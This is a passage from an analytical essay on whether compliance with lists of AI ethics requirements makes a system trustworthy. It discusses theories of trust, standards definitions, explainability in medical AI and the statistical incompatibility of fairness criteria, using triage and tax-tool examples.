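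Much depends on what "ought" means. A heart ought to beat at a certain rate in the sense that it is defective if it doesn't, but it has no obligation to its owner to do so. If a tumour detector ought to find tumours only in that sense, Simion and Kelp have still described more than a good track record, because their account distinguishes a malfunction from an unexpected result. But they haven't described the kind of obligation a friend takes on when she agrees to keep a secret.

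Choi also argues that trustworthiness can include doing more than one has to. Suppose one device has an obligation to navigate, and another has none but navigates just as dependably. Choi thinks the second device is at least as trustworthy, but it gets no credit on Simion and Kelp's account because it has no obligation to meet. They reply with an example of two nurseries that have identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker at the end of the week. Parents may prefer that nursery, they argue, but it isn't more trustworthy. The example is persuasive. If a system meets its requirements and still doesn't deserve trust, the reason is probably not that it lacks extras of this sort.

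### Trusting the people behind the system

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the Expert Group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in 2019. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, quote him and set out the reasoning that he shares with other sceptics:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
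2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems can't be trustworthy.

The sceptics think that calling a machine trustworthy or untrustworthy is a category mistake, like giving a number a colour. If they are right, even a tool that failed every item on the list would not be untrustworthy.

Ryan reaches this conclusion by breaking trust into its conditions. When one person trusts another to do something, she is confident that he will do it, believes he is competent, and is vulnerable if he fails. AI can meet these conditions, but it can't meet the other two, which are that she may feel betrayed if he fails and that she thinks he has some motive to do it, such as goodwill or a sense of what he owes her. Some theorists drop these last two and treat trust as a rational prediction, but Ryan replies that this is reliance. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust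 in Medical AI*, takes the same view of medicine, where AI systems "can be relied upon" but can't be trusted.

Ryan also worries that calling a driverless car trustworthy gives the manufacturer an excuse to blame the car for a crash caused by its software, when the manufacturer should answer for it. eBay buyers rely on the website and its algorithms, but they trust the company to deal with fraud. Ryan would therefore replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and use "trustworthy" only for organisations and the people in them.

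The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) goes further, arguing in *AI & Global Governance* that nobody should need to trust an AI system. In her view, trust holds between peers who believe each other's promises, and software is not a peer. Developers can instead build systems so that outsiders can find out what happened and hold the makers to account. They can log who wrote which code and why, test before release, and monitor afterwards, and they can be held liable if they can't prove that they took due care. Bryson points out that after every death caused by a driverless car, the public learned within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did. She warns that an AI system with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company".

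Logs help determine who is to blame after an accident. They are less useful to a patient deciding whether to accept the triage tool's ranking, although a supplier that expects to be held liable for its mistakes has good reason to test the tool beforehand.

Kelp and Simion answer the sceptics partly from ordinary speech. People say they trust their own car because it is almost new and well maintained, and distrust the neighbour's old wreck, which hasn't passed a safety test in years. A sceptic has to explain this talk as mistaken or loose, but that isn't hard to do, since people also say that the sun goes down. Kelp and Simion's other argument is practical. AI diagnoses some cancers much better than doctors do, and people may come to harm if they don't trust it enough to use it. This is a good reason to want patients to accept the software's help, but it isn't evidence about what trustworthiness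 is.

Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, seeks a compromise in which trustworthiness still requires goodwill, but not from the machine. The object of trust is a network made up of the technology, its designers, the company, and the legal and social institutions around them. AI is trustworthy if the technology is reliable and the other parties in the network are trustworthy. An assessment could then establish the technology's reliability, but it would have a hard time establishing anyone's goodwill.

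Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if every person in it means well and every machine in it is reliable. The triage example supports their objection. The nurses mean well and the tool ranks most people accurately, but patients who speak little of the local language still wait too long.

### A separate notion of trust for machines

Zanotti and colleagues think "trustworthy AI" is a useful term that the sceptics are wrong to reject. They point out that in the Expert Group's guidelines, accuracy and resistance to attack fall under only one of the seven requirements, so people need a term that covers the others as well. Their example is software that detects skin cancer, which does as well as doctors in tests and in many cases better. Some of these programs perform significantly worse on dark skin, and when one makes a mistake, it is almost impossible to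 reconstruct how. Zanotti and colleagues argue that demanding only that AI be reliable would leave out such faults.

They therefore propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI systems, with a common core. In both cases, the trustor is vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome, and the trustee has to be reliable, though reliability isn't enough. Suppose Jessie holds a rickety ladder while a colleague climbs it. Jessie's moral obligation not to let go on purpose gives the colleague some assurance. With an AI system, fairness, transparency, respect for people's autonomy and human oversight are supposed to provide similar assurance.

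Ryan could answer part of this. Software that misses cancers on dark skin is not reliable for patients with dark skin, so a buyer who asks "reliable for whom?" will find the fault without a new notion of trust. Opacity and oversight are harder to treat as matters of reliability. The comparison with Jessie is also weaker than it looks, because Jessie's obligation still holds when the ladder starts to slide in a way nobody foresaw, whereas a fairness feature covers only what its designers thought of.

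On this view, an AI system can be trustworthy in a sense specific to AI, but the Expert Group's list of requirements doesn't define that sense. Zanotti and colleagues decline to derive a definition from the list because the Expert Group didn't mean it to be exhaustive. They also mention a simpler reply to the objection that "trustworthy AI" is nonsense, which is to treat the phrase as a metaphor that is literally false but apt.

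### The engineers' definition

Engineers can work with a definition of trustworthiness that doesn't mention motives. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Verifying includes measuring and using objective evidence to show that the system does what people expect. According to the vocabulary's notes, the characteristics that matter depend on the product and the setting. The notes give fifteen examples, from accountability and accuracy to transparency and usability. They don't include fairness, but the list isn't meant to be complete.

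Reliability, another of the fifteen components of trustworthiness, is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Engineers therefore also distinguish reliability from trustworthiness, but they treat it as one component of many, and the others are no harder to understand.

Unlike the everyday idea of trustworthiness, the ISO/IEC definition requires verification. In the everyday sense, an honest stranger with no references is trustworthy even if nobody can check up on her, but under the ISO/IEC definition she isn't trustworthy until somebody can.

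The word "expectations" is also a problem. The health insurer discussed earlier uses a certified system to predict illnesses and raise premiums. If its customers have learned to expect overcharging, a system that overcharges them meets their expectations, and an auditor could verify that it does. The better reading is surely that stakeholders' expectations are what they may rightly demand, as a boss expects punctuality, and not what they predict. But someone then has to decide which demands are right, and whose prevail when the insurer and its customers want different things. The definition doesn't settle this, and engineers who try to will also have to argue about commitments and obligations.

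Compliance with ethics requirements is enough to make an AI system trustworthy in the ISO/IEC sense if the requirements match what stakeholders expect and assessors verify that the system meets them.

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) adopt the ISO/IEC definition and turn it into eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. Evaluators run tests suited to the system and convert the results to a scale from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). Certain results override the rest. For example, an AI agent whose rate of unsafe actions is 20% or more gets 0 for safety, however well it does on other safety tests.

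Raza and colleagues report a profile of scores because a single grade could let strong capability hide weak safety. They set no general pass mark and have yet to validate the framework in real settings. They fixed the eight dimensions in advance for every system, although users can add tests under each one for a particular purpose. Evaluators will therefore not test for something a patient expects if it fits under none of the eight, even though the patient is also a stakeholder.

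### Making compliance sufficient by definition

| Account | What makes something trustworthy | Can today's AI qualify? | Would meeting the list suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | It does what it undertook, out of goodwill | No | No, because people can comply out of fear |
| Commitment | It leaves no commitment unfulfilled | Only if its design or its supplier's promises count | Only if the list covers every commitment |
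| Function | It has a strong disposition to meet the obligations that come from its function | Yes | Only if the list covers them and is strict enough for the context |
| Social practice | It meets the norms that should govern its role | Yes | Only if the list contains the right norms |
| Network | The technology is reliable and the people and institutions are trustworthy | Yes, as part of a network | No, because the people also need goodwill |
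| Category mistake | Only people, or their organisations, can be trustworthy | No | No |
| Separate notion for AI | It is reliable and also ethically sound in design and use | Yes, in its own sense | Not on its own, because the list is open-ended |
| Engineering | It meets stakeholders' expectations verifiably | Yes | Yes, if the list matches those expectations and someone verifies it |

A defender of the requirements can avoid this dispute by defining trustworthiness as compliance. If "trustworthy" simply means "meets requirements 1 to 7", the completeness premise is true by definition and no counterexample is possible. The triage supplier's fee for each admission, for example, no longer counts against the tool, because none of the seven requirements mentions it.

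*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) comes close to a definition of this sort. It treats the trustworthiness of an AI system as a profile of capabilities that the system has to maintain over time in its setting. Ferrario uses this profile to define when a system is still the same system after its developers have retrained it. Roughly, it is the same if it performs the same technical function, is judged by the same trustworthiness criteria and stays at a compatible level of trustworthiness. A fixed profile is useful for that purpose and does no harm, because deciding whether a system is the same doesn't involve asking patients to rely on it.

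Many defined terms are also harmless in public use. In many countries, farmers may call carrots organic only if they meet certain rules, and shoppers more or less know this. "Trustworthy" is different because it already has an ordinary meaning that includes a recommendation. Calling something trustworthy tells people they can count on it.

Defining "trustworthy" as meeting the list of requirements doesn't justify that recommendation for every system that meets them. A patient who hears that the triage tool meets all seven requirements may sensibly ask whether it deserves her trust, but under the new definition she is only asking whether a tool that meets the requirements meets them. The hospital wanted to know whether to rely on the tool, and it learns nothing from the definition that it didn't know from the assessment. A committee could also make thousands of systems trustworthy under this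 definition by deleting a requirement, even if the systems themselves stayed the same.

*Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (Reinhardt, 2022) draws on a survey of roughly 100 guidelines and similar documents. These documents link trustworthiness to transparency, safety, privacy, fairness, economic growth and much else, but no single principle appears in all of them. Reinhardt warns that the word is turning into an umbrella term for everything good. The principles can also conflict, as transparency and privacy do when they apply to the same thing. If trustworthiness required meeting all of them in full, nothing could be trustworthy, so someone would have to decide how much of each is enough.

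Reinhardt adds that most of the guidelines overlook uncertainty and vulnerability. People need trust when they don't know how things will turn out and could be harmed if they go badly. Someone who understood everything about a system would not need to trust it. The patient in the emergency department doesn't have that understanding, and redefining trust doesn't give it to her.

The supplier's definition would not be enough to make the argument from compliance sound, because it makes only the completeness premise true. Any of the other three premises could still be false for the triage tool, which might then lack trustworthiness even as the supplier has redefined it.

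## Whether a list can be complete and whether every item is needed

The triage supplier's fee for each admission was a counterexample to the completeness premise, but a defender can answer it by adding an item on conflicts of interest. It is less clear whether adding items could ever make the list complete.

### Lists without a rationale

Simion and Kelp point out that a list could sort every familiar system correctly without anyone knowing why its items belong there. They ask, for example, why a list should include explainability but not transparency. A drafter who can't answer may have described only the typical trustworthy system. The list could then misclassify unusual systems, passing an untrustworthy one or failing a trustworthy one.

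A child who has seen only trout and cod might decide that a fish is anything with fins and a smooth body that lives in water. This list works for every animal the child has seen, but it also counts dolphins as fish. The child would have to come across a dolphin to notice the mistake, but a biologist who knows how animals are related could predict it.

General-purpose AI may be a case that the Expert Group's list doesn't fully cover. When the list was published in 2019, most AI systems did one job. A chatbot may answer questions about tax, poetry and chest pain, so a requirement that it be accurate doesn't specify which tasks it must do accurately. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that evaluators struggle to design representative tests for such systems, and that some faults may appear only in real use.

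A rationale would also help when lists disagree. Rees and Müller (2022), in *All that glitters is not gold*, compared the principles published by Google, the British government, the EU and the engineers' association IEEE. Only the British document omits lawfulness. Rees and Müller think the government was leaving that to existing legislation, which is a good reason, but a reader who sees only the list can't tell whether the omission was an oversight. Kowald and colleagues leave safety and data governance off their list of six requirements because they regard them as underlying the others, while the Expert Group includes both among its seven.

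The objection is a little unfair to the Expert Group, which derived its requirements from four principles and derived those principles from fundamental rights. That gives the list some rationale, although the four principles are another list and Simion and Kelp could ask the same question about them. A list without a rationale may also still be complete. Airlines' checklists are based largely on past accidents, and they are useful even to a pilot who doesn't know the reason for every line. The people who write lists for AI have had much less time to learn from accidents.

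### An item that most lists left out

Ethics guidelines can omit something as basic as whether an AI system works. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that writers on AI ethics have mostly assumed that it does. The paper cites a 2019 review that found few ethics guidelines acknowledged that AI might not work as advertised.

The technology often didn't work. Michigan's software for detecting unemployment benefit fraud falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Raji and colleagues searched a database of over 800 incidents and found 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology itself had reportedly caused harm. Some systems had design faults, and others were built for impossible tasks, such as identifying criminals from their faces.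 The database collects failures, so it can't show how common they are, but it does show that drafters shouldn't have assumed that systems work.

The assumption also affected audits. According to Raji and colleagues, auditors of hiring software mainly checked the four-fifths rule, under which each protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. They rarely checked whether the software could identify good employees. Given enough applicants, software that picked them at random would almost always pass such an audit. It would also need no personal data, and anyone could understand or overrule it, but it would be useless to an employer trying to identify good employees.

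This criticism fits some lists better than others. The Expert Group asked for accuracy under the heading of robustness. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for medical software strongly emphasise performance, and that the draft AI Act contained some performance checks. They criticised the US standards institute NIST for leaving out basic functionality, but NIST published a new framework the following year. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues, 2023) describes a taxonomy based on that framework, in which the first characteristic is "valid and reliable".

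So drafters can repair a list, even quickly. But people who relied on the earlier lists could not have learned from them that something was missing, and readers of today's lists cannot either. The 150-property taxonomy that Brintrup and colleagues describe surely has fewer gaps than a list of seven, but its length does not suggest that it is complete.

### Features that can count for or against a system

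Jonathan Dancy's *Moral Particularism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives a more general reason for doubt. Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing, or even count against it, in another. If a ball looks red, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. For someone who knows she has taken a drug that swaps red and blue, it is a reason to believe that the ball is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons can change in the same way. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, which is usually a reason to do it, but not when that person is a torturer at work.

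An item on a list of AI requirements can also count in favour of one system and against another. Accuracy makes a tumour detector better but makes software for hunting dissidents worse. Publishing how a system works is a good idea for loan scoring but a bad one for fraud detection, because fraudsters can use the information to avoid being caught. An assessor who scores each item separately will reward accuracy and openness even where they do harm.

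A defender has two good replies. First, the completeness premise concerns only systems that meet *every* requirement, and the software for hunting dissidents fails several others. Second, drafters can write exceptions into the list, such as "publish how the system works unless this helps people cheat it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that Dancy's critics apply the second reply to morality as a whole. They argue that reasons can depend on context in a regular way that someone could write down.

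Dancy thinks this process has "no obvious stopping point". For example, a promise is a reason to do what one promised, unless the act is immoral, or the promise was extracted by force, and so on. He admits that people may eventually run out of counterexamples. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity discusses a weaker view, that only some considerations vary in how they count and others always count the same way. Fairness could be one of the constant ones.

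Even if holism is true, a complete list may therefore still be possible, but it would have to state how its items affect one another, and seven headings don't do that.

### "And nothing else is wrong"

A drafter could make the completeness premise true by adding one last requirement: "and nothing else about the system makes it undeserving of trust." Any counterexample would fail this requirement, whether it involved the supplier's fee or a fault that nobody has thought of yet. Richard Holton proposed a similar clause in moral philosophy. On his account, "lying is wrong" means that an act is wrong if it is a lie and "that's it", where "that's it" means that no other moral principle overrides this one in the circumstances.

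An assessor would have trouble checking the new item. She could write down the further faults she will look for, but that only makes the list longer, and it may still be incomplete. Or she could leave the item open and use her own judgement, but then she has to decide for herself whether the system deserves trust, which is the question the list was supposed to help her answer.

Some existing items are almost catch-alls. Rees and Müller write that requiring AI to be robust "is akin to telling a human to be good". The Expert Group's demand that AI be ethical is an even clearer case. If every serious wrong makes a system unethical, no seriously wrongful system can meet that demand. However, no assessor has a test for every serious wrong.

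A catch-all is still useful. It would oblige an assessor who noticed the supplier's fee to report it, even if her form had no question about fees. She could also report that she had looked for other faults and found none, as a surveyor does after inspecting a house. That report would be evidence, but its strength would depend on where she looked and for how long.

### Complete for one narrow task

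Someone could perhaps write a complete list for a particular job, even if nobody can write one for AI in general. The medical software guidelines support this idea, because they covered a narrower field than most ethics lists and addressed whether the product works. Simion and Kelp also expect the right list to vary with the type of AI, because they derive it from what the system is for.

Software that reads handwritten postcodes for a letter-sorting machine, for example, should read nearly every code correctly, whoever wrote it, and pass doubtful ones to a clerk. It should keep no record of addresses, and outsiders shouldn't be able to tamper with it. After a few more requirements like these, it becomes hard to think of another way the software could fail its users at sorting letters.

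But suppose the postal service starts telling the police which districts receive the most mail from abroad. This requires only the running totals, so the software still keeps no addresses and reads postcodes as accurately as before. People who write to relatives overseas now have a new reason to distrust the system, so the list was complete only as long as nobody used the results for anything else.

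The drafter can add that restriction, so the reply succeeds in a limited form, since a list may be complete for one task, in one setting and for one purpose. That may be enough for sorting letters. A complete list is harder to write for the triage tool. Its task is also narrow, but the problem with the fee comes from the supplier's contract with the hospital, and a list of what makes a good ranking wouldn't include it. A general-purpose chatbot has no narrow task to which the list could be restricted.

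### Does a medical tool have to be explainable?

A list can also include unnecessary requirements. A requirement isn't strictly necessary if even one system deserves trust without meeting it. Critics have most often made this argument about explainability, which means that people can find out why a system gave a particular result. Many accurate systems are opaque, meaning that even their developers can't explain a particular result.

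The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine shouldn't insist on explanations. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, summarise his case before disputing it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks it matters more to patients that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", because choosing explainable software puts patients at risk if it is less accurate.

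Explanations can also do harm when they are plausible but wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) use the theory of knowledge to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that doctors have a reason to trust the results of a reliable algorithm, and that more transparency isn't always necessary.

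The comparison with aspirin is imperfect because a supplier can change its software at any time, while aspirin stays the same. This is a good reason to retest the software after each update, but it doesn't show that anyone has to explain its results. Some philosophers will also object that we should only rely on an unexplained tool, not trust it. But if their objection is that the tool lacks goodwill, explaining its results wouldn't change that.

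In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply to Durán and Jongsma that a justified belief doesn't by itself justify an action. A doctor may have excellent grounds for believing a tumour will grow, but whether to operate is also a moral question. This is right, but it doesn't make explainability necessary. The doctor may need to know whether her patient would prefer six quiet months to a risky operation, and she can learn that from the patient without understanding the software.

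A stronger argument for explainability is that it can reveal faults that ordinary accuracy tests miss. Researchers once trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as *less* likely to die than others. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care. A triage tool that had learned the same pattern might give them low priority. It would do well when tested on past records, but a doctor who could see how it treated asthma would spot the danger at once. A careful trial in real emergency departments might also reveal the fault, but an explanation is much cheaper and doesn't require anyone to be harmed first.

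Hatherley and colleagues add that an accurate tool doesn't automatically make patients healthier, because doctors and nurses have to act on its results. People sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it do well, and they are more likely to do so when they find it opaque. An invented example shows how this could matter. Suppose an opaque triage tool misses 20 out of 1,000 emergencies and an explainable one misses 30. Nurses can correct some of these mistakes. If they catch a tenth of the opaque tool's misses and half of the explainable tool's, the number of emergencies still missed is:

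*Opaque: 20 × 0.9 = 18*

*Explainable: 30 × 0.5 = 15*

The less accurate tool would then be safer, but if the nurses caught fewer than 40% of its misses, the opaque tool would be safer. A full comparison would also count correct rankings that nurses wrongly overrule. A hospital could measure all of this, and would learn more that way than from a general rule favouring either accuracy or explanations.

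The choice between accuracy and explainability may not always arise. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simpler models often do as well as opaque ones, particularly with well-organised data such as medical records. Hatherley and colleagues reject a blanket preference for accuracy, but even they don't want to ban opaque systems. Since London also rejects a blanket preference for simplicity, neither side treats explainability as strictly necessary.

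Developers can also leave the opaque system as it is and add a second program that explains its results afterwards, for example by highlighting the parts of a scan that influenced a diagnosis. Hatherley and colleagues object that such explanations are approximate and incomplete, and give a doctor who disagrees with the diagnosis little reason to change her mind. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and software more accurate. According to the review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, explanations may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending partly on how developers present them. Cinà and colleagues (2025), writing in *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*, stress how varied the techniques are. A hospital that reads only that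 a tool is "explainable" therefore knows little about what its doctors will see.

Outside medicine, the case for explanations can be stronger. Simion and Kelp think credit-scoring software probably has to be explainable, because people who are refused mortgages need to know how to improve their scores. They think diagnostic software needn't explain much to patients, who would understand little of it. But many patients could understand an explanation such as "the software has hardly ever seen skin like yours". Raji and colleagues add a condition that also applies to credit scoring, since advice on improving a score is useful only if the scoring works.

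### Requirements that can be outweighed

Dancy says a principle such as "don't break promises" can be understood as absolute or contributory. If it is absolute, breaking a promise is always wrong, whatever else can be said for the act. If it is contributory, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but other considerations may outweigh it.

Requirements for AI can be read in the same two ways. If explainability is a strict requirement, no unexplained system is trustworthy. If it can be outweighed, the lack of an explanation counts against a system, but high accuracy may make up for it. The medical examples are evidence against the strict reading but not against the other one. London and his critics largely disagree about how much weight explanations should have.

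Strict requirements also can't be traded off against each other, so if two of them conflict, no system can be trustworthy. A drafter who allows such a trade-off can't consistently treat both requirements as strict.

The Expert Group accepted that its requirements could conflict, and asked organisations to reason carefully about any trade-off and document it. If they could find no ethically acceptable trade-off, they were not to go ahead with the system in that form. The group also wrote that the need for explanations depends on the context and on how serious a mistake would be. Where nobody can explain a result, it suggested other measures, such as keeping records that auditors can check. As Kowald and colleagues note, the group also recognised that it is often impossible or undesirable for a person to be able to intervene in every decision.

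All this fits the reading on which a requirement can be outweighed, although the Commission's summary makes the seven requirements sound strict. A defender could make explainability strictly necessary again by rewording the requirement as "every trustworthy system is as explainable as its use demands". That is hard to deny, but an assessor can't apply it until someone decides how much explanation the use demands, which means weighing explanations against accuracy again.

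Some requirements may still be strict, or at least have a minimum that a system must meet however well it does on the others. A good candidate is the requirement that the system work at all. Raji and colleagues point out that people can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a product that works, but a product that doesn't work shouldn't be on the market. The hiring software that picks at random, for example, is useless even if it is easy to explain.

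A drawback of treating a requirement as outweighable is that failing it no longer gives a buyer conclusive grounds for rejecting a system. The requirement also includes no method for weighing it against other considerations, so two assessors could agree on every fact about the triage tool and still reach opposite verdicts. If the supplier admits that nobody can explain the tool's rankings, the hospital should ask how many more emergencies an explainable version would miss, and how many of those the nurses would catch.

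## From a general requirement to something that can be checked

The triage tool's assessors turned "be fair" into a limit on how far the rate of missed emergencies may differ between groups. The specification premise is that anything meeting such criteria also meets the requirement behind them. But somebody had to choose the groups, the kind of mistake and the size of the limit, and the word "fair" doesn't determine any of them.

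### The comparison with medicine

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt (2019) noted that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Many had settled on principles much like the four used in medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt thought the resemblance gave AI ethics more credibility than it deserved, because medicine has four things AI development lacks.

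- Common aims. Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, and doctors have fiduciary duties, meaning that they must act in their patients' best interests. AI companies owe such duties mainly to their shareholders. Nobody in AI development has the patient's place, so balancing public and private interests becomes a contest.
- A professional history. Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and it often learned from disasters. Nazi experiments on human beings led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to the Belmont Report of 1978 in the United States. AI developers come from many professions and share no such record.
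- Proven methods for putting principles into practice. Ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents help doctors decide particular cases, and doctors seldom consult the principles directly. Researchers have proposed ways to build values into software, but have mostly tried them in universities. These methods bring ethical questions into the design process without ensuring that the product reflects any particular value.
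- Accountability. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away her licence. Most software engineers need no licence, and the worst their professional associations can do is expel them.

Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis of research on codes of ethics, which found that merely having a code has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes make a difference only if organisations enforce them and make them part of their culture.

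Some AI systems benefit from medicine's safeguards because their users are doctors. The supplier of the triage tool has no fiduciary duty to patients. The doctors do, and they can overrule the tool, but this helps only when they notice that it is wrong.

### Agreeing on a principle

Part of Mittelstadt's argument doesn't depend on the comparison with medicine. He describes fairness and dignity as "essentially contested concepts", a term from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. People's political and philosophical beliefs lead them to understand such concepts in conflicting ways, several of which can be reasonable. Two head teachers may agree that admissions should be fair, but one may think this means admitting the pupils with the best exam results, while the other thinks it means giving extra credit to pupils from bad schools.

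Mittelstadt concludes that agreement on a principle doesn't justify the more specific rules people derive from it. If a family agrees to have a relaxing holiday, the father can't cite that agreement as support for a week of fishing. Drafters have to consider the technology, the setting and local norms when they turn a principle into a rule for AI, so they can't simply deduce the rule from the principle. Because they make ethical decisions at every stage, they have to justify each stage separately.

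For the triage tool, the stages might be:

1. The tool should be fair.
2. It should not serve some groups of patients worse than others.
3. Its rate of missed emergencies should differ by at most two percentage points between men and women, and between age groups.

Nearly everyone accepts the first statement. To get from it to the second, someone must decide that fairness is about groups, although some researchers define it as giving similar individuals similar results. Getting to the third requires several more decisions, including that missed emergencies matter more than false alarms. A patient who speaks little of the local language may accept the first statement and still have good reason to reject the third, because it does not cover her group.

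The assessors may still have chosen the right criterion, but they need an argument for it beyond everyone's support for fairness. Even contested concepts have clear cases. A tool that put every foreigner at the back of the queue would be unfair on any reasonable view. Drafters can therefore write criteria that exclude the worst tools without much controversy, but it is harder to write one that shows a tool is fair.

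### What the law has changed since 2019

When Mittelstadt was writing, AI had no unified legal framework that gave developers clear fiduciary duties. If one emerged from AI ethics, he wrote, "a principled approach could be deemed successful". EU legislators have since partly created such a framework with the AI Act.

The point about accountability has weakened the most. In 2019, a company that broke its own voluntary code mainly risked its reputation. Under the Act, authorities can fine companies and order them to correct their systems, although the high-risk rules don't start to apply until December 2027. Mittelstadt also recommended licensing developers of high-risk AI, but the Act doesn't do this, so an engineer whose negligence harms patients can't be punished by losing a licence.

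The claim that AI lacks methods for putting principles into practice is also weaker now, because European standards bodies have a procedure for turning legal duties into technical instructions. But the procedure is not yet proven for AI. Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025), in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, expect developers to struggle with the Act as they did with the EU's data protection law, where part of the difficulty was relating legal demands to technical choices. They propose a common vocabulary for linking what each part of a system does to the requirements it may help or harm. A recommender, for example, might make a service more consistent but reduce variety by favouring popular items. They add that the vocabulary should not serve as a "stamp of approval".

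The law has done less to change developers' aims. The AI Act is a product safety law, so it can require the triage supplier to sell a safe tool, but not to put patients before shareholders. Legislators also cannot give AI developers a long professional history.

Mittelstadt's point about agreement and justification is as strong as it was in 2019. Legislators can make a fairness criterion binding, but it may still be a poor measure of fairness.

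### Two versions of a tax tool

The choice of criterion matters partly because even a good tool usually can't satisfy every plausible one. Suppose a tax office uses software to flag returns that understate income. The software checks 100 self-employed people, of whom 50 have understated their income, and 100 employees, of whom 20 have. In both groups, it catches 80% of the people who understated their income and wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

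The error rates are the same for both groups, which seems fair, but a flag is less reliable for employees. The software flags 40 self-employed people correctly and 10 wrongly, so 80% of those flags are right, while it flags 16 employees correctly and 16 wrongly, so only half are right. If inspectors treat all flags alike, they will investigate employees on much weaker evidence.

Suppose the engineers then improve the software so that it wrongly flags only 4 honest employees. A flag is now right 80% of the time in both groups, but honest self-employed people are four times as likely as honest employees to be flagged.

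| | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right | Honest people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, both versions | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% | 20% |
| Employees, first version | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 50% | 20% |
| Employees, second version | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 80% | 5% |

Statistical parity, another common criterion, requires the software to flag the same share of each group. Both versions fail it, because they flag 50% of the self-employed but only 32% or 20% of employees, depending on the version. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh (2026), who works at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, writes that many legal and professional frameworks use statistical parity. Bargh advises checking how far the groups differ in their share of true cases before relying on statistical parity.

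### The general result and its exceptions

The relation behind these figures appears in an equation by Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Let *p* be a group's base rate, which is the share of its members who are true cases. Let *PPV* be the share of flags that are right, *FPR* the share of other people whom the tool wrongly flags, and *FNR* the share of true cases that it misses. Then:

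*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

The equation follows from counting. In a group of 100 people, the tool correctly flags 100 × *p* × (1 − *FNR*). Multiplying this by (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* gives the number of people it wrongly flags. Dividing that number by the 100 × (1 − *p*) people who aren't true cases gives *FPR*. For employees in the second version, *FPR* is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%.

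If the base rates differ between two groups, a tool whose flags are equally reliable in both can't also have the same false positive and false negative rates in both, unless none of its flags are wrong.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, and both findings were correct. In the Florida county the data came from, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, if the ratings were equally reliable and missed the same share of reoffenders in each group, Black defendants who did not reoffend would have to be about 1.6 times as likely as white ones to be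 rated high-risk.

A related theorem, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, covers tools that give each person a probability instead of a flag. It concerns three conditions:

- Calibration within groups. Of the people to whom the tool gives a risk of 30%, about 30% should turn out to be true cases in each group.
- Balance for true cases. They should have the same average score in both groups.
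- Balance for everyone else. They too should have the same average score in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool can predict every case perfectly. For the conditions to hold approximately, one of these exceptions must also hold approximately. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, so the tax office would face the same limit if it replaced the software with experienced inspectors.

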